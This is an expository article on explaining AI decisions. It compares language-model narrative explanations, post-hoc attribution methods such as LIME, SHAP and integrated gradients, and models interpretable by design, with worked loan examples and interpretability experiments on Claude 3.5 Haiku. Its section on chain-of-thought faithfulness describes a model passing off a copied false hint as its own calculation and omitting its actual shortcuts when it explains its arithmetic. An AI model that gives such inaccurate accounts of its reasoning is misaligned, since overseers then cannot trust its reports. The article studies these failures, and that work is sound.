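# Explaining AI decisions: narrative explanations, post-hoc methods and models interpretable by design

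## Three ways to explain a decision

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again, so the people affected often have good reason to ask for an explanation. There are broadly three ways to provide one. A language model can write out the reasons in ordinary prose, a separate procedure can analyse the finished system, or engineers can build the system so that a person can read its workings directly as the explanation.

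A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The inputs, such as income, debt and length of the loan, are called features. The output is a prediction, which an institution turns into a decision, for instance by refusing everyone whose predicted risk is above some threshold. A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The numbers a layer holds while processing an input are its activations. A language model is a large neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by repeating that prediction.

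Anyone who has the weights can inspect every one of these calculations, but they don't come in steps a person would recognise. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, compare a neural network with a decision tree, a model that works like a flow chart. Each node of the tree is a rule one can read, but it is far from clear what a node of a network represents or contributes to the prediction. A model's size also matters. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes a strict test of whether a person could take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A deep enough decision tree fails that test, and a small network may come closer to passing it.

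A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the term also covers models that are merely proprietary. Disclosure would make a simple proprietary model understandable, but it would do little for a network with billions of weights.

### One refused applicant

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and debt, each either high or low. It approves an applicant only if income is high and debt is low. The four combinations are equally common, so it approves one applicant in four. One applicant it refuses has low income and high debt.

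A language model that receives the application and the decision might write this:

> We could not approve your loan because your existing debts are high, which leaves little room for further repayments. Reducing what you owe would put you in a stronger position.

A method that scores features would instead give income and debt a score of −1/8 each. These scores divide equally the difference between the average approval rate, 1/4, and this applicant's result, 0.

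The third explanation is the rule itself: approve if income is high and debt is low, otherwise refuse.

The letter is fluent, and debt does count against this applicant. But if the applicant pays off the debt and applies again, the model will refuse again, because income is still low. The scores are exact by their own definition, and they don't show whether changing one feature would be enough. The rule shows this, but the lender can provide it only if somebody built the model as a rule. If a neural network had learned the same behaviour, nobody could read the rule off its weights, and the lender could offer only letters and scores.

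### The three families

A narrative explanation is an account in ordinary language, written by a language model, of why a model decided as it did. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) credits the term to a 2022 design framework by Hartmann and colleagues, who wanted explanations that adapt their content and style to the audience. A model's narrative explanation of its own output is called a self-explanation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) explains that when somebody asks a language model for its reasons, the model runs again, predicting one piece of text after another exactly as it did for the answer. This procedure does not require the model to consult the weights or activations that produced the answer.

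A post-hoc method explains the outputs of a finished model, most commonly by producing an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the model as a function f that takes d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), to a single number f(x). An attribution method returns a score for each feature, φ₁ to φ_d, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to f(x). Most of the methods the paper surveys are designed to return scores that add up to the difference between f(x) and the output for some reference case. For the refused applicant, the two scores of −1/8 add up to the difference, 0 − 1/4. SHAP, the most widely used attribution method for tables of data, works this way.

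An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) more precisely requires the readable parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The rule in the loan example meets this requirement, because editing the debt condition changes the lender's decisions. In real lending, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted into a probability) partly because people can interpret it, according to a FICO technical report that Lipton cites.

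The families partly overlap. A letter written after the decision is post-hoc in the plain sense of the word, and Lipton classifies text explanations as post-hoc. They are still worth separating because an attribution method has to run the lender's model or look inside it to get its numbers, while a language model can write the letter without doing either.

| Family | When the explanation arises | What it is made from | What guarantees that it is true of the model |
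|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative explanation | Usually after the decision; before the answer in a chain of thought | Whatever text the language model receives: the application, the decision, sometimes feature scores | Nothing in the way it arises; it needs testing against the model |
| Post-hoc method | After training, often for one decision at a time | The finished model's outputs on altered inputs, or its internal numbers | For attributions, mathematics can guarantee properties of the scores (such as adding up), but not that they describe the computation |
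| Interpretable model | At the design stage, before any decision | The model's own parts | The explanation is the computation, as far as the readable parts extend |

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard account of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and complained that researchers kept conflating the two. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation that simply repeated which features the audience said they would have relied on themselves would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

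Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons, and assumes that the model used those reasons. Asking the judge whether the reasons seem right doesn't solve the problem, because someone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and not need one. Popularity with readers is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* summarises 2025 experiments by Martens and colleagues, in which general users considered narratives more convincing than SHAP scores alone in 93% of cases. This result doesn't show whether the narratives or the scores were true of the model.

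An explanation that looks implausible can also be correct. Suppose an explanation of a film-review classifier gives most of the weight to words like "the" and "a". Lyu and colleagues note that the explanation might be wrong, or the classifier might actually rely on those words because of a quirk in its training data. If it does rely on them, this odd explanation may be the most useful one available.

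Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs. The letter to the refused applicant, for example, names only one of the two features that matter.

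Explanations also differ in how much they cover. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local interpretability, meaning the reasons for a specific decision such as a loan rejection, from global interpretability, meaning the patterns present in general. The letter and the two scores are local explanations, while the rule is global. One can work out any local answer from the rule, but correct local explanations need not add up to a correct picture of the whole model. An applicant mostly wants a local explanation, while a regulator looking for bias wants a global one.

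### Hard cases

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, adds the sides and answers 30 cm. Because a language model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, the written steps can influence the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud. A chain of thought therefore differs from the lender's letter, which came too late to influence the decision. It also partly meets Gao and colleagues' criterion for an interpretable model, since editing a step may change the answer.

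A chain of thought makes a model only partly readable, because the activations that select each word remain as unreadable as before and may carry reasons that never appear in the text. Barez and colleagues therefore require that each step matter (if the model gives the same answer after somebody replaces a step with its negation, the step was idle), that the answer depend on the steps, and that the text disclose every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they concede that a model might reason badly and report it accurately. A chain of thought is best classed as a self-explanation once somebody reads it as the model's reasons, and it then needs the same testing as any other self-explanation. Many researchers skip this testing. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and they estimate that 21.7% rest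 a method or a safety claim on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so.

Language models can also put feature scores into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists six systems that do this. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used credit data to train a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) to predict bad credit risk. They computed SHAP scores for a refused applicant, then gave a language model the three largest scores, the applicant's profile and the averages among accepted applicants. One of the resulting letters names the loan's 48-month length as the most influential factor, compares it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and adds that the applicant's credit history counted in their favour.

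This is a narrative explanation based on a post-hoc method, so it can fail in two ways. The text may misreport the scores, and the scores may misdescribe the model. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat the scores as the ground truth for the text, which makes the first error checkable but doesn't address the second. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanation methods, uses a language model to put scores into words and by design never prompts it to say why the classifier decided as it did. That precaution is reasonable, but it also guards only against the first error. The comparison with 18 months comes from the profile and averages in the prompt, and the SHAP score doesn't establish that an 18-month loan would have been approved.

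The last awkward case is research that examines the inside of a finished network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced an internal pattern associated with Texas that became active before it answered "Austin". They tested this hypothesis by replacing the Texas pattern with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

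This is post-hoc in its timing, because the model was already finished and nobody had designed it to be readable. Gao and colleagues also classify it as post-hoc but separate it from attribution, which I think is right in terms of method.

SHAP and similar methods vary the inputs, record the outputs and condense the results into one number per feature, without claiming anything about what happens in between. Lindsey and colleagues made a claim about an intermediate state and then ran a test that could have refuted it. This approach takes a great deal of human effort for each question, and Gao and colleagues add that such fine-grained findings are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model. Another limitation is that the Texas pattern belonged to a surrogate, a more readable model trained to imitate the original. Šekrst and Geld still accept the test as the best available standard,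 because the changed answer came from the original model.

Šekrst and Geld examine a hybrid, the natural language autoencoder, which produces narrative explanations from a model's activations. One copy of the model turns an activation into an English description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards a close match between the two activations. Šekrst and Geld object that a close match shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that such a description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

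### Two camps

The decisions of early expert systems were fairly easy to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Models that learn from data have no hand-written rules to list, and as they spread, researchers began to promise "interpretability" without agreeing on what it was. In 2016 Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined. He sorted the existing work into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information can be extracted from it. A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They also remarked that most evaluation still relied on researchers recognizing interpretability when they saw it.

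Researchers later split into two camps along the lines of Lipton's division. Rudin urged people making high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticized review papers for universally failing to distinguish between the two.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes what each camp believes. The intrinsic camp holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. The post-hoc camp holds that people can also explain black boxes, even if it is difficult, and that black boxes will be useful for a wider range of tasks. Part of the disagreement is about how companies tend to work, which is to start with an existing general-purpose model and think about explanations later. The post-hoc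 camp accepts this as a fact to work with, while the intrinsic camp considers it short-sighted.

Madsen and colleagues think neither post-hoc methods nor models interpretable by design have achieved much. Researchers keep proposing new post-hoc methods that fail tests of faithfulness, while supposedly interpretable networks often have an interpretable part that takes its input from a part people can't interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying, like any other.

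Madsen and colleagues discuss several newer directions, including the self-explaining model, which outputs both a prediction and its reasons. They call it potentially quite dangerous because a black box writes the explanation, and they found little evidence that current self-explanations are faithful. But they note that the same weights produce both outputs, so the model could in principle draw on everything that led to the prediction. Sarkar is more pessimistic, arguing that if a model has no access to information about how it produced an answer, its explanation cannot reflect that process. The argument is valid, but whether language models lack this access has to be tested by experiment.

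## What it means to know the causes of an output

Before an experiment can show whether an explanation is faithful, someone has to decide what kind of cause the explanation should identify. Asking why a model rejected an applicant can mean at least three different things.

The input question is how the output would change if part of the input changed. Anyone who can run the lender's model can answer it. The model refuses the applicant with low income and high debt. It would still refuse if only the income or only the debt changed, but would approve if both changed.

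The internal question asks which steps inside the model produced the output, for instance whether the model used the debt figure at all.

The world question is about what causes what in the world the model describes, such as whether paying off debt makes people more likely to repay a new loan. Answers to the input question are a poor guide to these causes. If somebody raises the income on the application and changes nothing else, the model still rejects it. But a person who finds a better-paid job may use the money to pay off the debt, and then the model approves the application. A model's use of a feature also doesn't show that the feature affects repayment, since the model can use a suppressor variable, which has no statistical link with the outcome and only helps to cancel noise in another feature. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions describe associations, that reading them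 as causal requires assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

### Three programs for one rule

The input question and the internal question are easier to confuse, because it seems that enough tests of inputs and outputs should eventually reveal the steps. They don't, even for the loan rule, which has only four possible inputs. Here are three programs that apply it:

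| Program | How it decides | Last value it stores before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program | Reads the income and refuses at once if it is low; otherwise reads the debt and approves if that is low | Whether the income passed |
| Table program | Finds the applicant's combination in a four-row table and returns the decision written there | The row number |
| Minimum program | Scores high income as 1 and low income as 0, scores low debt as 1 and high debt as 0, and approves if the smaller score is 1 | The smaller score |

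A tester could try every possible application and still not know which program the lender runs, but the right explanation depends on which one it is. If an applicant has low income and high debt, the checking program stops after reading the income, so a letter that gives the debt as the reason misdescribes that program's steps. The minimum program does compute a score from the debt.

SHAP assigns −1/8 to each feature whichever program is running, because it uses only the outputs. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the axioms of attribution. It requires that models computing the same function receive the same attributions. This is sensible for a method meant to answer the input question, but no method that satisfies it can answer the internal one.

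Intervening on a stored value can do better. Suppose Ana has low income and low debt, Ben has high income and high debt, and all three programs refuse both. We then run each program on Ana's application but, just before it decides, replace the last value it stored with the value it stores for Ben. In the checking program, Ana's "fail" becomes Ben's "pass", so the program reads her debt, finds it low and approves her. The table program now has Ben's row number and refuses her. The minimum program also refuses her, because the smaller score is 0 for both applicants.

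To distinguish the table program from the minimum program, we need to swap a value at an earlier step in the computation. The minimum program holds a separate score for income. Replacing Ana's 0 with Ben's 1 gives her two scores of 1, so the program approves her. The table program has no separate income score to replace.

### Explanations as simplified causal models

The weights of a neural network don't provide a simpler algorithm that people can follow, or evidence that the network carries it out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory of causal abstraction, which defines mathematically when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one.

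A causal model in this theory has variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from the others. Both the checking program and the network are causal models, and the network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. To claim that a network carries out the checking program, a researcher has to say which activations represent "income passed" and how to translate their numbers into "pass" or "fail". The claim is correct if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the program.

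The usual test is the swap performed on Ana and Ben. Call the network L, the simple algorithm H, and the variable under test X. Let L(b; X ← s) be the output of L on a base input b after somebody overwrites the activations assigned to X with the ones L has on another input s, and let H(b; X ← s) be the output of H after the same swap. The hypothesis about X passes if

L(b; X ← s) = H(b; X ← s)

for every pair of inputs b and s. When s and b are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the equation only requires the network and the algorithm to give the same ordinary output. All the evidence about internal steps comes from the other pairs. Methods that look only at inputs and outputs also fit into the theory, as the extreme case in which the simple model has nothing between its input and its output.

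Large networks seldom match a simple algorithm perfectly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate abstraction. Researchers often report the share of pairs that pass. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that these researchers have an advantage over people who study brains or economies because they can measure and change every variable in a network exactly.

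A faithful explanation is a correct, simplified causal model of the computation. Barez and colleagues adopt this definition for chains of thought. Under this definition, a chain of thought need not mention every multiplication, but it must include the causes that matter, and everything it includes must be correct.

### Four conditions

This definition can be spelled out as the four requirements that Barez and colleagues place on a chain of thought: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

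A step is causally irrelevant if it makes no difference to the answer. In the triangle problem, a model may calculate the hypotenuse as 16 cm, then add the correct length, 13 cm, to the other two sides without mentioning the change, so the 16 does not affect the answer.

A conclusion does not causally depend on the stated reasoning when something else determines it. Suppose the same problem includes a false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model may copy that total into its last step and answer 32 cm, presenting it as its own calculation.

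An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out an important cause. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one but omitted the lookup-table shortcuts that researchers had found inside the model.

Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the standards that apply to it, such as logic or the law. If a lending model refuses people for having an unlucky house number, its reasoning is unsound, even though an explanation that reports this reason is true of the model. Barez and colleagues don't strictly require soundness, but they go on to call the four conditions jointly necessary, and these two statements are hard to reconcile. Dropping soundness fits the definition better, because a correct causal model of bad reasoning is still correct.

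Relevance and dependence need some adjustment for a letter written after the decision, because editing the letter cannot change the decision. For such a letter, the factor it names has to matter to the decision. If the lender runs the checking program, the letter that gives the applicant's debt as the reason fails on relevance. It also fails on completeness because it leaves out the income.

### From Dallas to Austin

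The experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas was an intervention of this kind. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "Austin". The model might have gone in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence in its training data. Both routes produce the same word, so the output alone can't show which one the model took.

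The researchers first needed candidates for the intermediate step. Single neurons in a language model typically respond to many unrelated things, so the team built its surrogate, or replacement model, from 30 million artificial units, only a few of which are active at once. They call these units features, though they are different from the features of a loan application. A researcher labels a unit by reading passages of text that activate it. An attribution graph then shows, for one prompt, which active units influenced which others on the way to the output. The team removed weak connections and grouped units with related meanings, so that several units about Texas became one node.

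In the Dallas graph, one path ran from Dallas to Texas, and another ran from the word "capital" to a group of units that promote the names of capitals. Both led to a group that promotes "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude. The team settled its labels and groups before measuring any effects, then intervened on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the capital-naming group largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the capital-naming group, Claude continued with words that weren't capitals.

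The researchers swapped Texas for California by suppressing the Texas group and activating the California group, which they took from a second graph made with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't account for the answer. The two-step hypothesis predicted this specific answer, whereas damaging a network can produce all sorts of wrong ones.

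The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut alongside genuine two-step reasoning.

### How far the method reaches

The replacement model is the weakest part of the argument. Šekrst and Geld observe that researchers judge it by whether its outputs match the original model's, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as in the example of the three programs. The match is also imperfect, so the graphs contain "error nodes", which make up the difference between the two models and cannot be interpreted.

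A graph also can't explain how a language model's attention patterns arose. Attention moves information from one word to another, and the replacement model copies its attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed. For example, when Claude picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to units that mark the correct option but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

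Even the intervention results need to be read carefully, because the technique holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento". They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

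Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that the work took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Some of this work has since been automated. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had the language model GPT-5 mini describe and group the units, for about 5 cents per small graph and 60 cents per large one. They tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, using 100 questions like the Dallas one, and the procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. Patel and colleagues regard the graphs as a source of hypotheses, which still have to be tested.

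Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have also made progress on the replacement model problem. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced the city-to-state-to-capital task through the actual neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, without training any artificial units. They found small sets of neurons for specific steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's output by adjusting them. They ranked the neurons using a simplified version of the network but ran the final tests on the original. I find this reassuring about the Dallas result, because a method that doesn't depend on artificial units found a similar intermediate step in a different model.

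### More than one correct explanation

Even with better tools, several incompatible explanations might all pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 ways of reading each circuit as a series of logic gates. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR by swapping intermediate values. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in all of matching them to the network's activations. In further experiments, fewer than 2% of the networks allowed exactly one such match.

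Swaps told the programs apart in the loan example because everybody knew where each program stored its values. In a network, the researcher chooses which activations to call "income passed", and different choices can make incompatible algorithms fit the same network.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger network, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model's task was to choose which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. They searched for a circuit that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the combined total. Each scored 100% on the task, and removing either one from the full network cut accuracy to about 46%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid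 ways to do a task and shouldn't be presented as *the* mechanism.

I'm less sure what this implies about the intact model. The search covered roughly 32,000 connections and rewarded circuits that worked with everything else switched off. A circuit that can do a task in isolation may not do it the same way when the rest of the network is running.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports experiments in which the rest of the network kept running. In one, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same every time. The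 answer depended on a roughly constant signal, and there was no evidence that the signal carried anything specific to the capital in question. Setting the neurons to zero could not have distinguished these two possibilities. The Dallas experiment is stronger than a deletion test because it put in different content and got the corresponding answer.

Yavuz also studied two-step questions in three small models, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. If 12 neurons mattered in the expected way, copying their values from the one-step question about the Eiffel Tower's country would push the model towards "France". This kind of shift occurred in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, at least two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each produce the shift alone. Such alternatives were common when the model's preference for the right answer was weak (13 of 15 cases)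 and less common when it was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, and so calls this comparison exploratory.

It is also difficult to explain how a model performs a whole task, rather than how it produced one answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when standard search methods are given a mixture of two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms, they return a single circuit, which can still score as highly faithful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from large components overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks, while circuits built from single neurons are specific to a task but too inconsistent to characterise it in general.

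Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a model's behavior can have several valid explanations. Someone who only wants to predict or control the model may be content with any that work, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But a loan applicant who asks whether the lender's model used her debt would not be satisfied with two valid explanations, one in which it did and one in which it didn't. She can rely only on claims that the valid explanations share. In the Dallas example, the experiments support the claim that a representation of Texas influenced the answer. They don't show that this was the only route to "Austin", and the direct connections in the graph suggest that it wasn't.

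## How post-hoc methods compute an explanation

Most post-hoc methods address the input question, not the internal one. They run the model on altered inputs, or measure how sensitive its output is to small input changes, and then report either attributions or a single altered input. For the refused loan applicant, the main methods give seemingly contradictory answers.

To write the loan rule as a formula, let x₁ be 1 for high income and 0 for low income, and x₂ be 1 for low debt and 0 for high debt. The rule is then f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, because the product is 1 only when both are 1. The refused applicant, with low income and high debt, is the input (0, 0).

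### The gradient

The gradient gives each feature the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model such as 3x₁ + 2x₂, the gradient is the coefficients, 3 and 2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients for a neural network in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It also takes little computation, since the software that trains networks computes gradients anyway.

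For the loan rule, ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁, so the refused applicant gets 0 for both features. This is correct because a slightly higher income has no effect while debt is high, nor does slightly lower debt while income is low.

But the gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is 0, even though only this feature could have made the output 1.

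### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, looks at a wider area. It fits a surrogate, usually a short weighted sum, that imitates the model near one input:

1. Describe the input by components that are either present or absent and that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Switch off random subsets of these components many times, and record the model's output each time.
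3. Give each altered input z the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Find the weighted sum g, with at most K components, that makes the total of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered inputs. Explaining a prediction by an image network took around ten minutes.

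The refused applicant's case can be solved exactly because there are only four possible applications. If the squared distance is the number of changed features, the original application has weight 1, each of the two applications with one change has weight w = exp(−1/σ²), and the application with both changes has weight w². The model outputs 0 for the first three and 1 for the last. The best weighted sum then gives each change a coefficient of w/(1 + w), which is about 0.02 for σ = 0.5 and 0.27 for σ = 1, and approaches 0.5 as σ grows.

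So a narrow neighbourhood makes both features look irrelevant, and a very wide one makes each look worth half an approval. Neither fit is a mistake. In the narrow neighbourhood, nearly all the weight falls on three applications that the lender refuses, so a model that always predicts refusal is a good imitation there. But a reader who sees only the coefficients cannot tell which σ produced them.

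LIME can still be very useful for catching a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which had nothing to do with either. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They also point out that LIME cannot explain some models. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain why.

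### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 method for fairly dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant.

The calculation starts from a value function v(S), the model's average output when the features in the set S have this applicant's values and the others are unknown. Adding feature i to S changes the value by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the feature's marginal contribution. With d features in total, the SHAP score is a weighted average of these contributions over all sets S that don't contain i:

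φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which the features in S come first and i comes next. One can therefore get the same scores by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one causes.

The average output is 1/4 when nothing is revealed, because the lender approves one applicant in four. Revealing either the low income or the high debt first lowers the average to 0, because the lender approves nobody with a low income or high debt.

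| Order | Change when income is revealed | Change when debt is revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Debt, then income | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 |
| Average | −1/8 | −1/8 |

This is where the applicant's two scores of −1/8, or −0.125, come from.

A higher income alone would not recover 0.125, because it would put the applicant in Ben's position, and the lender refuses Ben. A lower debt alone would put the applicant in Ana's position, and the lender refuses Ana too. Changing both features raises the output from 0 to 1, which is four times the gap that the scores divide up. Each feature gets its score only from the order in which it comes first, when the other feature is still unknown and the applicant could belong to the approved quarter. Learning the second feature changes nothing, because the first has already made refusal certain.

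The scores are more helpful for Ana. Her income gets −3/8 and her debt gets +1/8, and income is the only thing she would need to change. The scores are less helpful for the refused applicant because either feature alone is enough for a refusal, and a sum of separate contributions can't represent that.

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is a LIME-style regression with a particular choice of weights. These weights force the weighted sum to match the average output when no feature is known and the actual output when all features are known. The sum can be wrong when only some features are known. For the refused applicant, it predicts 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 when one feature is known, but the true value is 0.

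Calculating the scores exactly requires v for every subset of the features. Two features have 4 subsets, but 20 features have more than a million, so software usually samples subsets or takes shortcuts that work for one type of model. For a linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

### Integrated gradients

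Sundararajan and colleagues solved the problem of the flat gradient by measuring it along a whole path. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline x′, an input chosen for comparison, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This is the average gradient along the path multiplied by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. In practice, software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path. For the tiny network with input 2 and baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output.

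For the refused applicant, an approved applicant is a natural baseline. The path then runs from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and each feature's gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0, averaging 1/2. Each feature changes by −1, so its score is −1 × 1/2 = −1/2.

This path passes through inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which no applicant can have, because the application form allows only high or low. The scores still depend on what the model does at those inputs. A network that computes x₁²x₂ makes the same four decisions as one that computes x₁x₂, but its integrated gradients scores are −2/3 for income and −1/3 for debt.

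Attributions can still help an engineer find a fault in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a chemistry network and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This prompted them to inspect the architecture, and they found that it wasn't fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

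### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to somebody who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved an income of £45,000. To find such a statement, software searches for an altered input x′ that solves

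min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the original input. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes to the input. The software keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to y′.

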